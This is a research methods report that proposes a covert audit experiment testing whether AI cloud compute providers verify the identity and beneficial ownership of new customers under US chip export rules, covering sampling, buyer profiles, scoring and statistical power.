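The probability that a buyer gets the goods is the probability that the seller makes an offer multiplied by the probability that the offer leads to delivery. Suppose 40 percent of compute providers would offer chips to an unknown company without asking who owns it, but a later check would stop three-quarters of those deals. The company could then rent from 10 percent of providers (0.40 × 0.25).

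A large email study would measure the 40 percent accurately but would not measure the effect of the later check. A delivery test of three providers would most likely find nothing wrong, because the chance that all three turn the company away is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Researchers could estimate the effect of the later check by following a random sample of the offers through to delivery.

The little evidence available suggests that sellers usually keep to their initial offers. In Sharman's first study, sellers of shell companies asked for the same documents at the end as at the beginning. GAO never learned whether the suppliers that agreed to ship in 2007 and 2016 would have done so, but two suppliers in the same trade did ship in 2022. Neither kind of seller is much like a large cloud company with a compliance department, so this is only weak evidence about compute providers.

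A single delivery proves that every check between the buyer and the goods can fail. This is true however the investigators chose the seller, and the seller cannot reply that it would have caught the buyer later. But a handful of deliveries shows almost nothing about how often the checks fail. Even if GAO had picked its three regulators at random for the 2016 test, one license in three attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. For the 2022 purchases, GAO first looked for "viable" vendors, and its public report omits how many it ruled out, so readers cannot work out even a rough rate. The MIT test is the exception, because it covered enough companies to give a meaningful rate and the DNA was actually delivered.

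GAO could often do without a placebo profile because no seller should supply radioactive material to a buyer with a forged license, however it treats other customers. A placebo profile matters more when selling to the risky buyer is lawful, as it was for the DNA and the military goods and generally is for renting out eight chips. Without an ordinary customer for comparison, researchers can't tell a seller that checks nobody from one that checks carefully and was fooled. They also can't tell whether a seller refused because of the risk or because it refuses all small new customers.

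GAO was also acting for Congress, and Esvelt's team had the FBI's approval, so they could go further than university researchers working alone. But compute is logistically easier to test all the way to delivery than any of these goods. A researcher could rent eight chips, log in to confirm that they work and cancel within the hour, with nothing dangerous to return. An order for several hundred chips usually means a contract for weeks or months, so most studies could afford to pursue one only until the provider makes an offer.

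## How would a study of compute providers be designed?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a covert test of how compute providers check new customers. This section therefore describes a possible design, and researchers could borrow most of it from the shell-company and bank experiments.

The closest proposal for AI chips relies on providers' own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers report twice a year, to BIS or an accredited auditor, how much computing each customer used. Providers would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and their running time in seconds, and support the total with billing records. These reports could reveal a very large customer, but not who was behind the account if the provider had never asked.

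A study of data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, is closer in method. California law lets people request the data these firms hold about them, and the firms must first verify who is asking. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) counts what 454 brokers required. Nearly all required an email address (444) and a name (431), but only 17 required an official identity document. A study of compute providers could count what providers require in the same way, and researchers would also randomly vary who was asking.

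### Making a list of providers

The bank researchers could use SWIFT's list of banks, but no regulator or network keeps a list of firms that rent out AI chips. Researchers would have to merge commercial directories, which differ widely in how many firms they include.

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), an AI cloud rating by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks 323 providers and reviews 77 of them. It ranks only managed clusters, so the reviews are a poor guide to firms that mainly rent out single machines. None of its ten rating categories covers customer identification.

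viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026) has the longer list, with 588 operators in July 2026. It comes from a commercial directory that sells sponsorship, and it counts the chips that operators advertise without inspecting them. It classes 375 operators as running their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and leaves 105 unclassified. But it could confirm from network records that only 157 of the 375 run their own networks, so researchers would do well to classify each firm again themselves.

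Both directories probably miss firms that find customers through introductions or advertise only in a local language. Searching country by country, as the shell-company team did, would add some of them. The firms still missing may well be laxer about checking customers than the rest. Allred and colleagues suspected the same of company sellers without websites.

The study should include resellers, even though they don't own the chips, because they deal with the buyer. Resellers of the same cloud may all follow that cloud's policy, so the analysis should group them rather than treat them as independent. On a marketplace, many separate hosts own the chips, but the platform typically runs the accounts and payments, so the platform is usually the firm to test.

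Suppose researchers can test 200 providers. The table divides viabandwidth's directory into groups, excluding 32 platforms that fall outside IaaS because they run the software for the customer. The sample includes all seven of the largest clouds and a proportional share of the other providers.

| Group | Providers in the directory | Providers in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Largest global clouds | 7 | 7 |
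| General-purpose clouds | 201 | 71 |
| Specialist AI clouds and hosts | 185 | 65 |
| National and regional clouds | 80 | 28 |
| Marketplaces and distributed networks | 83 | 29 |
| Total | 556 | 200 |

SemiAnalysis's own categories would also work. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* lists them as traditional giants, large AI clouds, emerging AI clouds, national AI clouds, brokers, platforms and aggregators.

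Only 339 of the 588 firms in the directory list the H100, so not all of them are useful subjects. Researchers could list the providers in each group in random order and go down the list until they had enough that rent out H100s or newer chips.

A purely random draw would include only two or three of the seven largest clouds, although three of those seven dominate the wider cloud market. Researchers should therefore report results both per provider and weighted by size. The per-provider results show what a buyer would find by trying one firm after another, while the weighted results are more useful to a government that wants to know how much compute is available without a customer check.

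### Sign-up pages and sales teams

Because software runs most sign-up pages and people answer most sales enquiries, researchers should treat the two channels as separate studies, with separate results.

In the sign-up study, a researcher would mostly list the fields that each provider requires. These fields are generally the same for everybody, so the researcher can record them for all 200 providers in a few weeks without random assignment. Varying the buyer becomes useful only after the form is submitted, when the software may hold an account for review or limit which chips a new customer can use. Similarly, the data brokers typically requested everything at once on their web forms, but 23 that took requests by email wrote back for more information.

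A salesperson can ask follow-up questions, look up the company or pass the enquiry to a colleague, so the study has to wait for the whole exchange to finish. It also needs random assignment because salespeople differ. A salesperson who expects a large order will often suggest a video call, a difficulty the shell-company researchers largely avoided because their industry works by email. If the researcher accepts, the tester's manner becomes part of the experiment, which written audits were meant to prevent. The simplest remedy is for every buyer to reply with the same sentence asking for the details in writing, and for researchers to record the invitation separately. Some providers will then lose interest, and the pilot should show how many.

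The two studies should use different companies. A provider's customer database may link a sign-up to an earlier enquiry from the same firm, and the salesperson would then know more about the buyer than the researchers intended.

In the 200-provider example, both approaches are sales enquiries.

### Who is asking?

Buyers can differ in the company's age, its home country, the size of its request and whether its beneficial owner is visible. The example varies only the company's age and whether its owner is visible.

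| | Established firm (placebo profile) | New company |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Eight years | Two months |
| Beneficial owner | Named on the website and in the company register | Not named; the register shows one director |
| Home country | A low-risk country | The same country |
| Request | 64 H100s for three months | The same |
| Website and email | Professional, on the company's own domain | The same |

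An order for 64 H100s should be large enough to interest a salesperson. It would cost roughly $370,000 for three months at about $2.65 per chip-hour, the May 2026 price for one-year rentals that Measured AI's *Neoclouds* takes from SemiAnalysis. The order comes to about 1,013,000 TPP, or 8 percent of the threshold in the remote-access rule.

The new company does not mention its owner, as most start-ups would not until asked, but it does not refuse to either. Egan and Heim expect ordinary companies to have ownership details to hand, since their banks need them too, so a refusal would be suspicious, like the statements of the bank customers who valued secrecy.

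Because the example changes age and ownership together, it can show that providers respond to the combination but not which of the two they noticed. Separating them takes four buyers: old and new companies, each with and without a visible owner. Testing two home countries as well would take eight buyers, and adding two order sizes would take sixteen. The bank experiment could use 32 versions of its email because it sent more than 15,000 emails. With 200 providers, it seems better to make a single comparison, since testing sixteen buyers would give weaker evidence about each difference.

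A larger study that varied the home country should use several countries at each level of risk, as the shell-company researchers did.

The study should test order size separately because it is the feature most closely tied to policy. Heim and colleagues point out that customers who need enough chips for the most advanced models are few by definition, so providers could adopt the more involved checks that other industries use. Heim and Egan would apply full KYC only above a threshold and watch for trends below it. If providers already think this way, they should ask for identification more often as orders increase from eight to 64 to 800 chips.

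For an order of 800 H100s in a foreign data center, the established firm is no longer a pure placebo, because the remote-access rule may require the provider to look into that firm's parent company too. A provider that questioned the new company but accepted the established one without questions would be responding to risk, but it might still have missed a covered customer. For orders of this size, researchers should report how often each company is asked about its parent, as well as the difference between the two rates.

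### Random order, timing and a pilot

Each of the 200 providers receives two approaches, one from the established firm and one from the new company. Within each group in the provider table, a computer picks half the providers (or as near to half as an odd number allows) to hear from the established firm first. The others hear from the new company first. The shell-company team used the same blocking.

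Approaching the same provider as both companies makes the comparison more precise because each provider serves as its own control. A provider that never answers strangers will ignore both companies and add nothing to the gap. Suppose that, of 200 providers, 40 ask both companies for the owner's identity, 120 ask neither, 30 ask only the new company, and 10 ask only the established one. The new company is then asked by 70 providers, or 35 percent, and the established one by 50, or 25 percent. The gap of ten points comes entirely from the 40 providers that asked only one company.

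This design's weakness is that the first approach may affect the second. A provider that found the new company odd might tighten its checks before the established firm writes, which would shrink the gap. Researchers can look for this by analysing only the first approaches, about 100 from each company. That comparison is less precise, but each provider is answering its first email from the study. If the result differs greatly from that of the full data, the result from the first approaches is more trustworthy.

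A gap of three months between the two emails to each provider, the minimum in the earlier experiments, would make it less likely that the same salesperson remembers the first one. If researchers sent 20 first emails a week, they would send the last of them in week 10. Each provider would get its second email 13 weeks after its first, so the second emails would go out from week 14 to week 23. With a month for late replies, the fieldwork would take a little over six months.

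The provider market can change a lot in six months. SemiAnalysis's count of providers rose from 209 in November 2025 to 323 in September 2026, so researchers should fix their list at the start and report how many firms closed or merged before the second email. The remote-access rule may change as well. A study that began in January 2027 would still be running when the comment period ended and when the February deadline for existing arrangements passed. Random order would protect the comparison between the two companies, because about half of each company's emails would go out in each wave, but the overall rate would still mix providers' behaviour before and after any change.

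Researchers should register a plan before contacting any provider, as the shell-company team did. The plan should state the main outcome, the groups, the exact wording of the messages, the grounds for excluding a provider and the version of the remote-access rule that applies on each date. Registries generally let researchers keep a plan private until the study ends, so a provider could not find it by searching.

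A pilot with perhaps 20 providers outside the main sample would show whether the emails read like genuine enquiries, how long replies take and how often salespeople insist on a call. Former sales staff at AI clouds could advise on what an ordinary customer asks for, as company sellers did for the shell-company team. The researchers should leave the pilot results out of the final figures, because they may change the emails after the pilot.

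### Where each approach stops

Each approach to a provider should continue until it shows what the provider requires, then stop. If researchers stopped at the first request for a passport, they would not learn whether the provider also asks about the owner, the parent company or the purpose of the rental. After the provider's first substantive reply, every buyer should ask the same neutral question, "What else would you need to know about our company before we could start?" Researchers should record separately what the provider asked for before and after that question, because a prompted salesperson may list checks that nobody would otherwise have made.

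| Channel | Last step | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Online sign-up | The page asks for an identity document, or the account is ready to start a chip | Checks that heavy use would set off later |
| Sales enquiry below the threshold | The provider has said what it needs, sent a contract or declined | Checks between the contract and the handover |
| Sales enquiry above the threshold | The provider has said what it needs, quoted a price or declined | Everything from negotiation onwards |

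If a provider did not reply, researchers would send one reminder and stop pursuing the inquiry after a month. If a provider asked for documents, the buyer would thank it and say that the company no longer needed the chips. Researchers would not send identity papers, false or genuine, to any provider.

For a random sample of small orders, researchers could go beyond signing up and start the chips. Renting eight H100s for an hour would cost about $21 at SemiAnalysis's price, though on-demand prices are often higher.

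Researchers could enquire about renting enough compute to pass the remote-access threshold, but they could not realistically complete the deal. The 758 H100s needed would cost about $48,000 a day at the same price, or $17.6 million over the one-year term for which SemiAnalysis quotes it. The contract would also keep scarce chips from a real customer. If the buyer had a parent in a covered country, completing the deal could create the violation that the researchers wanted to measure. Because the study would stop at the enquiry, it would miss the hard questions that some providers ask only after sending a friendly quote and before signing.

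### Detection, empty shelves and shared data

A provider that recognises a test may behave better than usual. SemiAnalysis accidentally showed this when it sent providers its rating criteria on 6 August 2025, before testing their clusters (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*). Many then seemed to delay handing over their clusters for weeks while they rushed to meet the criteria, and some patched critical security holes they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. These were technical tests, but adding a question about ownership to an email template is easier than fixing a cluster, so a warning would probably distort a KYC study at least as much.

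Providers can still recognize covert emails as a test, especially in an industry of a few hundred firms whose staff know each other. Allred and colleagues varied the subject lines and wording of their emails, then checked whether particular texts produced different results. Accounting for this did not change their conclusions. Researchers studying compute providers should do the same, assigning the texts at random to both companies. They should also record any reply in which a provider says it suspects a test, and repeat the analysis without those providers.

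A provider's failure to reply is harder to interpret when it has no chips to sell. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply "has gone to zero", which is presumably an exaggeration. A provider without spare chips may ignore both companies, or answer only the one that looks like a better long-term customer. Asking for chips several months ahead would help, and so would sending a harmless enquiry like the one the banks received. When Allred and colleagues sent such an enquiry to the company sellers that had ignored them, fewer than 5 percent replied, which suggests that most of the silent firms were not avoiding a particular customer.

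Shared fraud data could also undermine the design, because the analysis assumes that one provider's answer does not depend on what happened at another. Many online businesses use the same payment processors and fraud-scoring services, so a sign-up that looks suspicious at one provider may make the buyer look riskier to the next. Heim and Egan recommend that compute providers share information about customers approaching the KYC threshold, in case a customer splits its work among several of them. There is little public information on how much providers share now.

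If such sharing happens, later approaches will face more checks than earlier ones. Researchers can test for that trend because the order of providers is random. They can also limit the effect of sharing by using several companies for each profile. With five, each company would contact 40 providers in the example, and a bad score for one would affect only a fifth of the approaches. When a fraud filter blocks a sign-up, the researchers should record the block and stop, because trying again with different details would no longer measure how the provider treats an ordinary new customer.

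### A website that looks too thin

The new company is meant to differ from the established firm only in its age and visible owner. If it also has a one-page website and a free email address, it may look like a scam, and providers may delete its message without considering who owns it. BIS lists a small online presence as a separate warning sign, so this would add a strong third difference between the buyers.

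Both companies therefore need equally good websites and equally well-written emails. Before the study starts, researchers could show the material to people who have worked in cloud sales and ask them to guess each company's age and business, and how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the panel thinks the new company is probably fake, the researchers should improve the website before sending anything. A later study could add a thin website on purpose, as a separate feature.

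The established firm is harder to produce because nobody can create eight years of accounts, staff and old web pages in a month. A company bought off the shelf would be old enough but would lack that history. The researchers would probably need real firms that agree to take part, which also bears on the legal question of whether they should invent any of the buyers.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

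In a 1993 chapter on hiring experiments, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made a subtler criticism of audit studies. Even if researchers match two applicants perfectly on everything the employer can see, employers may be less certain about one of them. That difference can create or hide a gap in the results when employers think equally well of both applicants on average.

Suppose a compute provider asks for identification whenever a buyer seems riskier than some limit. Impressions will vary from one salesperson to the next, and probably more for a new company than for an established one, because salespeople have less to go on. Suppose also that the two companies seem equally risky on average, that the limit is one unit above that average, and that impressions are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the established company and 1 for the new one.

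The limit is then two standard deviations above the average perceived risk for the established firm, and 2.3 percent of providers ask it for identification. For the new company, the limit is only one standard deviation above the average, and 15.9 percent ask. The study finds a gap of nearly 14 percentage points although average perceived risk is the same for both. If providers are much stricter, with the limit one unit below the average, 97.7 percent ask the established firm and 84.1 percent ask the new company, so the established firm is now asked more often.

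David Neumark proposed a correction in 2012 that requires researchers to randomly vary another feature that providers care about, such as order size, for both kinds of buyer. Suppose a larger order raises the perceived risk of either company by 0.25 units. In the lenient case, requests for identification rise from 2.3 to 6.7 percent for the established firm and from 15.9 to 22.7 percent for the new company. These are shifts of 0.5 and 0.25 standard deviations, respectively. If the larger order has the same underlying effect on both companies, impressions of the new company must be twice as spread out. Researchers can then remove the effect of the spread, and in this case they would find no difference in average perceived risk. Neumark applied the method to data from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment and still found discrimination against applicants with Black names.

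The correction assumes that order size affects both companies equally, which is doubtful here. A provider may find a request for 128 chips routine from an established firm but alarming from a company formed in October. Varying a second feature, such as rental length, would partly test this assumption, since both features should imply the same difference in spread. In the 200-provider example, both companies could request 128 chips instead of 64 from half of the providers, though a sample of that size would give only a rough correction.

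The objection also matters less for a KYC study than for a hiring study. An employer who rejects someone because of uncertainty about a whole group may be discriminating, but uncertainty about an unknown company is a good reason to ask who owns it. The uncorrected gap still measures whether providers check the new company more often. Researchers need Neumark's method to explain the gap or to predict it for orders much larger than those they tested.

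## How should a provider's response be scored?

The shell-company researchers needed only five outcomes because they could score every reply against a single FATF standard. Rules for compute providers differ in what a provider must find out, so a study should first record which checks each provider makes and then compare them with any rule. The scale below has seven outcomes.

| Outcome | What the provider does | Where a rule or guideline calls for it |
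|---|---|---|
| No reply | Ignores the enquiry and the reminder | Nowhere |
| Refusal | Declines to serve the buyer | Sanctions law, if the buyer is on a list |
| Offer with no visible identity check | Quotes a price or opens an account without asking who the buyer is | Nowhere |
| Contact check | Verifies the person who is writing | The 2024 proposal, for foreign individuals |
| Company check | Asks for proof that the company exists | The 2024 proposal, for foreign companies; the 2025 guidance to chip sellers |
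| Owner check | Asks who owns or controls the company | The 2024 proposal, for beneficial owners; the remote-access rule, for ultimate parents; India's 2022 order |
| End-use question | Asks who will use the chips and for what | The 2025 guidance; some chip export licenses; India's 2022 order |

A provider may ask about end use without asking for identification, so coders should record each check as a separate yes or no. They should also record questions about the beneficial owner and the ultimate parent separately.

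The details of each rule affect the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) left out national identity numbers as too burdensome and allowed providers to verify customers without documents, so a coder applying it could not mark a provider down merely for failing to ask for a passport. The end-use row includes licenses because the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires companies applying to export certain chips to China to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is. The Chinese cloud firm receiving the chips can help with that list only if it knows who its users are.

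End-use questions are the hardest to code because a salesperson who asks "What will you be training?" may only want to recommend the right cluster. Coders should count the question but note whether the provider linked it to export rules or asked for a written statement.

### Checks the buyer cannot see

A provider that makes an offer without asking questions may still have checked the customer. Providers told the Commerce Department that sign-up requirements varied but normally included an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. With little more than that, a provider can verify the card, compare the customer's name with sanctions lists and buy a fraud score, which is a software estimate of how likely the sign-up is to be fraudulent. It can also open the account with a low limit on chips and review the account later.

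| Hidden check | What it can establish | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Card verification | The card works and the billing details match | A small temporary charge on the researchers' card |
| Sanctions-list matching | The name given is not on a list | Interviews after the study; a request for the contact person's data |
| Fraud score | The sign-up does or does not resemble past fraud | Differences between buyers in delays, holds and limits |
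| Company look-up | The company has a register entry and a website | Visits recorded by the buyer's own website |
| Low starting quota | Nothing about identity, though it limits possible harm | The limit itself, and the questions that follow a request for more chips |
| Later review | The account's use does or does not look suspicious | A random sample of accounts kept open for a month |

None of these methods is very reliable. Security software often opens links in emails automatically, so a visit to the buyer's website doesn't show that a person looked at it. European and Californian laws let people request the data a company holds about them, but this works only if the contact is a real person, and the provider may withhold how it checks for fraud. Random assignment reveals a hidden check only if the check changes how the provider treats one of the buyers. If a provider compares both buyers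 with a sanctions list and finds nothing, its replies will look the same as if it had never checked.

Researchers could therefore interview a random sample of the providers that made unquestioned offers, after the fieldwork ends. They should ask for a dated record of any check, because a seller's account of its usual practice can be wrong, as GAO found with one distributor of military goods. If 60 of 200 providers made such offers, and 12 of the 30 interviewed could show that they had verified the buyer's identity some other way, the estimated share of providers making no identity check would fall from 30 to 18 percent.

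Researchers cannot score a provider just by finding that it ran a hidden check, because many hidden checks establish very little. Matching a customer against a list tests only the name the customer gave. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* warns that the US government's combined screening list will not show unlisted companies that a listed company half owns. The rule it describes would extend export restrictions to those companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule through 10 January 2027, so researchers should not score providers against it until the suspension ends.

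Later reviews have limits too. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, keep their own keys and run software in isolated hardware that the cloud operator cannot look into. A provider may therefore notice a large training run from its billing records but be unable to tell what the model is for.

### How to count silence

In the first shell-company round, 4,365 of the 7,146 approaches got no reply, and 616 of the 2,781 replies offered a company without requiring identification. The rate of non-compliance with the FATF standard depends on what the silent firms would have done if they had replied.

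| Assumption about the silent firms | Calculation | Non-compliance rate | Dodgy Shopping Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would have sold without identification | 616 ÷ 7,146 | 8.6% | 11.6 |
| They behave like the firms that replied | 616 ÷ 2,781 | 22% | 4.5 |
| All would have sold without identification | (616 + 4,365) ÷ 7,146 | 70% | 1.4 |

Whatever the silent firms would have done, the rate for these approaches must lie between 8.6 and 70 percent. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who developed the method. The 22 percent figure is an estimate that is right only if silent firms resemble those that replied. The gap between the bounds equals the share of approaches that got no reply, here 61 percentage points, so writing to more firms would narrow it only if a larger share answered. For the United States, where 78 percent of approaches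 got no reply, the bounds are 9 and 87 percent.

For a buyer who wants an anonymous company, no reply is as bad as a refusal, and 8.6 percent is the share of approaches that succeeded. Researchers need the bounds to estimate how many firms would skip the check if they did deal with the buyer, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

The upper bound is very unlikely to be the true rate. Findley and colleagues found that refusal rates hardly differed between high- and low-risk customers, and inferred that only a small minority of firms were soft screeners. That inference is indirect, since a firm may ignore a customer it would not openly refuse. But if most silent firms never answer foreigners, it makes sense to exclude them and look at how the rest behave.

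A harmless enquiry like the one the banks received would help researchers do this. Suppose 120 of 200 compute providers answer the new company, and 30 of them make an offer with no visible identity check. The bounds are 15 and 55 percent. If 50 of the 80 silent providers also ignored the harmless enquiry, researchers could exclude them, and the bounds for the remaining 150 would be 20 and 40 percent. These narrower bounds apply only to providers that answer strangers, and only if the 50 ignored the harmless enquiry for reasons unrelated to screening.

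Comparisons between two buyers should count the providers that don't reply, because otherwise a change in who replies can look like a change in how carefully they check. If 60 of 100 providers answer the established firm and 30 ask about its owner, the rate among replies is 50 percent. If only 40 answer the new company and 24 ask, the rate is 60 percent. Providers seem to check the new company more, but the rate could rise this way even if no provider asked any extra questions. It would be enough for 20 providers to stop replying, if 14 of them would not have asked about the owner. The rate across all 100 approaches falls from 30 to 24 percent.

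### Providers that check everyone

In the earlier 200-provider example, the 40 providers that asked both companies for the owner's identity were no more sensitive to risk than the 120 that asked neither. But the 40 may fully comply with a rule that requires an owner check, while the 120 clearly would not, unless they had checked in a way the researchers couldn't see. Researchers should therefore publish the share of providers that asked each company, as well as the difference between the two shares. A single score that combined how often providers ask with how sensitive they are to risk would penalise those that check everyone.

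A provider that asks everybody about ownership can still respond to risk in other ways, for example by asking only the new company about end use, so researchers should calculate the gap separately for each check on the scale.

They should also avoid labelling individual providers as sensitive to risk based on two emails. In the example, ten providers asked only the established firm about its owner, most likely because a more thorough salesperson happened to answer that email. If chance works equally in both directions, about ten of the 30 that asked only the new company also did so by chance. That leaves about 20 that responded to risk, and the study's data don't show which ones.

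The 2024 proposal would have put more weight on the level of checking than on sensitivity. It called for "risk-based" procedures, but the Bureau of Industry and Security defined that term by the provider's services, its ways of opening accounts, the information available to it and its customer base. A provider could satisfy much of that definition while treating all its foreign customers alike. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies, argued that providers would have to verify everyone, including Americans, because they couldn't otherwise be confident that a customer isn't foreign. If that is right, careful providers should show no gap in an audit that compares American and foreign buyers under such a rule.

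### Turning away honest customers

A provider can fail by accepting a buyer it should have checked or by refusing an honest one. If ten of 1,000 new companies are hiding a parent in a covered country, a provider that refuses every new company stops all ten but turns away 990 honest customers. A provider that asks nothing serves all 1,000, including the ten. A provider that asks about ownership might stop seven and lose 20 honest companies that can't produce their documents in time. A study that counted only unchecked offers would give the best score to the provider that refuses every new company.

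Honest start-ups are at particular risk of being refused because they show many of the warning signs in the 2025 guidance. BIS tells chip sellers to watch for customers that give only a home address for a large order, or whose premises are a virtual office or a lawyer's office. Many founders work from home and use their lawyer's address in the company register. The guidance treats these signs as reasons to investigate further, but a busy provider may find it easier to refuse the customer.

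Cost makes that more likely. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review, while the department estimates $39 for a customer identity check. At the price used earlier, renting out eight H100s for a day brings in about $509, so even the cheapest bank review would use up nearly all the revenue. The coalition represents firms that would have to pay for the checks, and a bank's review covers much more than identity, so the cost for most customers is probably far closer to the department's figure. But a provider that expects checks to be expensive has a reason to refuse small new customers altogether.

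To measure this error, researchers can count refusals in which the provider never asked for information that could have cleared the buyer. Some of these refusals will have innocent causes, such as a lack of chips, but those should affect both companies about equally. If providers refuse the established firm in 12 of 200 approaches and the new company in 26 of 200, being new and having no visible owner makes a refusal seven percentage points more likely. Alongside this figure, researchers should report how much more often providers fail to reply to the new company. Coders should also note whether a refusal gives a reason or a way to appeal. The 2024 proposal called for providers to plan for customers they could not verify, and suggested redress as one possible measure.

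### When nationality becomes discrimination

The researchers in the shell-company and bank studies used countries such as Pakistan to signal risk, so a firm that asked a Pakistani customer more questions than a Norwegian one would have scored well for sensitivity to risk. In an audit that tests for discrimination, the same result would be evidence of discrimination.

American chip controls mostly avoid this problem because they focus on companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the license requirement for chip exports depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as it does under the remote-access rule. A provider that questions a Singapore company about its Shanghai parent is therefore applying the rule as intended. The rule does not require the provider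 to refuse a British-owned company because its sales contact was born in Shanghai.

Employment can also signal risk, whatever a person's nationality. In the export regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, a condition for some approved data-center operators covered "persons of any nationality" employed by the government of a covered country. The November rule may have removed this condition, but the condition's wording shows that a regulation can describe a risky connection directly instead of using nationality as a proxy.

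The law on refusing customers varies by country. In the United States, a statute from 1866 bars racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Supreme Court has read it to cover ancestry and ethnic characteristics but not national origin alone. British equality law explicitly covers nationality, with exceptions where other legislation requires the distinction. A provider's legal position is strongest when it asks every customer the same questions about headquarters and ownership and acts on the answers. Its position is much weaker if it asks only people with Chinese names, or refuses them without asking.

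A study could test for this by randomly giving the contact person a Chinese or an English name while keeping the company, its headquarters and its visible owner the same. Equal treatment would then be the right result, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. A provider might argue that the name made it suspect a hidden Chinese parent, but asking every customer about ownership would address that suspicion.

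### Coding the replies

Two people should code every exchange independently, as in the first shell-company round, with a third settling disagreements. They should not know which company wrote the email, because a coder who expects providers to be tougher on the new company may read an ambiguous reply to it as tougher than it is. An assistant can first remove names, dates and company details from the replies, though some clues will remain.

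The codebook needs rules for ambiguous replies. Researchers can develop these rules from the pilot and register them before the main study. For example, the reply "Please send your usual KYC documents" does not specify whose documents the provider wants. Many of the banks' requests were similarly unclear, so "person unclear" should be a separate code.

Researchers should calculate the agreement rate for each check before the third person resolves any disagreements, and report it. This rate can be misleading when an outcome is rare. If each coder finds an end-use question in 5 percent of exchanges, two people assigning that code at random at that rate would still agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With actual agreement of 92 percent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)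 ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is poor. If each coder instead finds an owner check in 20 percent of exchanges and they agree on 90 percent, kappa is about 0.69, which most researchers would accept. A low kappa usually means the definition is unclear, and the researchers should then rewrite it and have both people code all the replies again.

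## How many providers and approaches would be needed?

A study of 200 compute providers could detect a gap of 15 percentage points in how often they check two kinds of buyer, but only if both kinds of buyer write to every provider and enough providers reply. It would probably miss a gap of five points, and it could not rank individual providers.

### What power means

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose providers who reply would ask 50 percent of new companies for their owner's identity, but only 35 percent of established firms, a true gap of 15 points. One study might find a gap of 8 points and another 20, because each covers only some providers on some days. The standard error measures how much these estimates vary. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that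 large less than 5 percent of the time, which means it must be at least 1.96 standard errors.

With 167 replies to each buyer, the standard error is 5.3 points, so the observed gap must reach about 10.5 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The true gap of 15 points is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so about 80 percent of such studies would find a significant gap. Every calculation below uses the same significance level and 80 percent power, which is the usual target.

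If each provider hears from only one buyer, the number of replies needed for each buyer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 50 and 35 percent, this gives 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or 167. The last column of the table assumes that 40 percent of providers reply, about the same share as in the first shell-company round.

| Rates of checking | Gap | Replies needed per buyer | Approaches needed per buyer |
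|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | 91 | 228 |
| 50% and 35% | 15 points | 167 | 418 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 385 | 963 |
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 1,562 | 3,905 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the sample. Even the 15-point gap requires about 840 providers in total, more than the 556 in the directory from which the example study draws its 200. The study needs a still larger sample if researchers count silent providers as not having checked, because the rates across all approaches are then 20 and 14 percent. Detecting that six-point gap takes 612 approaches per buyer.

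With only 200 providers and 40 replies to each buyer, power falls to 28 percent. The observed gap would have to reach 21 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate the true gap of 15 points.

An audit experiment can easily be too small to detect a large gap reliably. Brian Libgober emailed 96 California lawyers, posing as people accused of drunk driving, and varied the sender's apparent race, gender and income. Lawyers answered 37.5 percent of the emails with white names and 18.75 percent of those with Black names. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, calculated that a repeat of the same size would have only a 53 percent chance of detecting a gap that large.

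### Sending both buyers to every provider

The example study gets more information from the same number of providers by having both companies approach each one. Forty providers asked only one of the two companies about its owner. If the type of company made no difference, each of these providers would be equally likely to have asked either company. They split 30 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 450 tries. This calculation is McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, which ignores the providers that treated both companies alike. Researchers who sent enquiries from Czech and Roma senders to the same unemployment specialists also based their power calculation on this test, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2022).

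The number of pairs needed depends on the gap, g, and the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, d. The formula in Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for statistical software, amounts to

n = [(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)) ÷ g]²

Detecting a 15-point gap would require 85 pairs if the two results differ in a quarter of pairs. That is 170 emails answered by 85 providers, compared with 334 emails answered by 334 providers in a design with separate groups.

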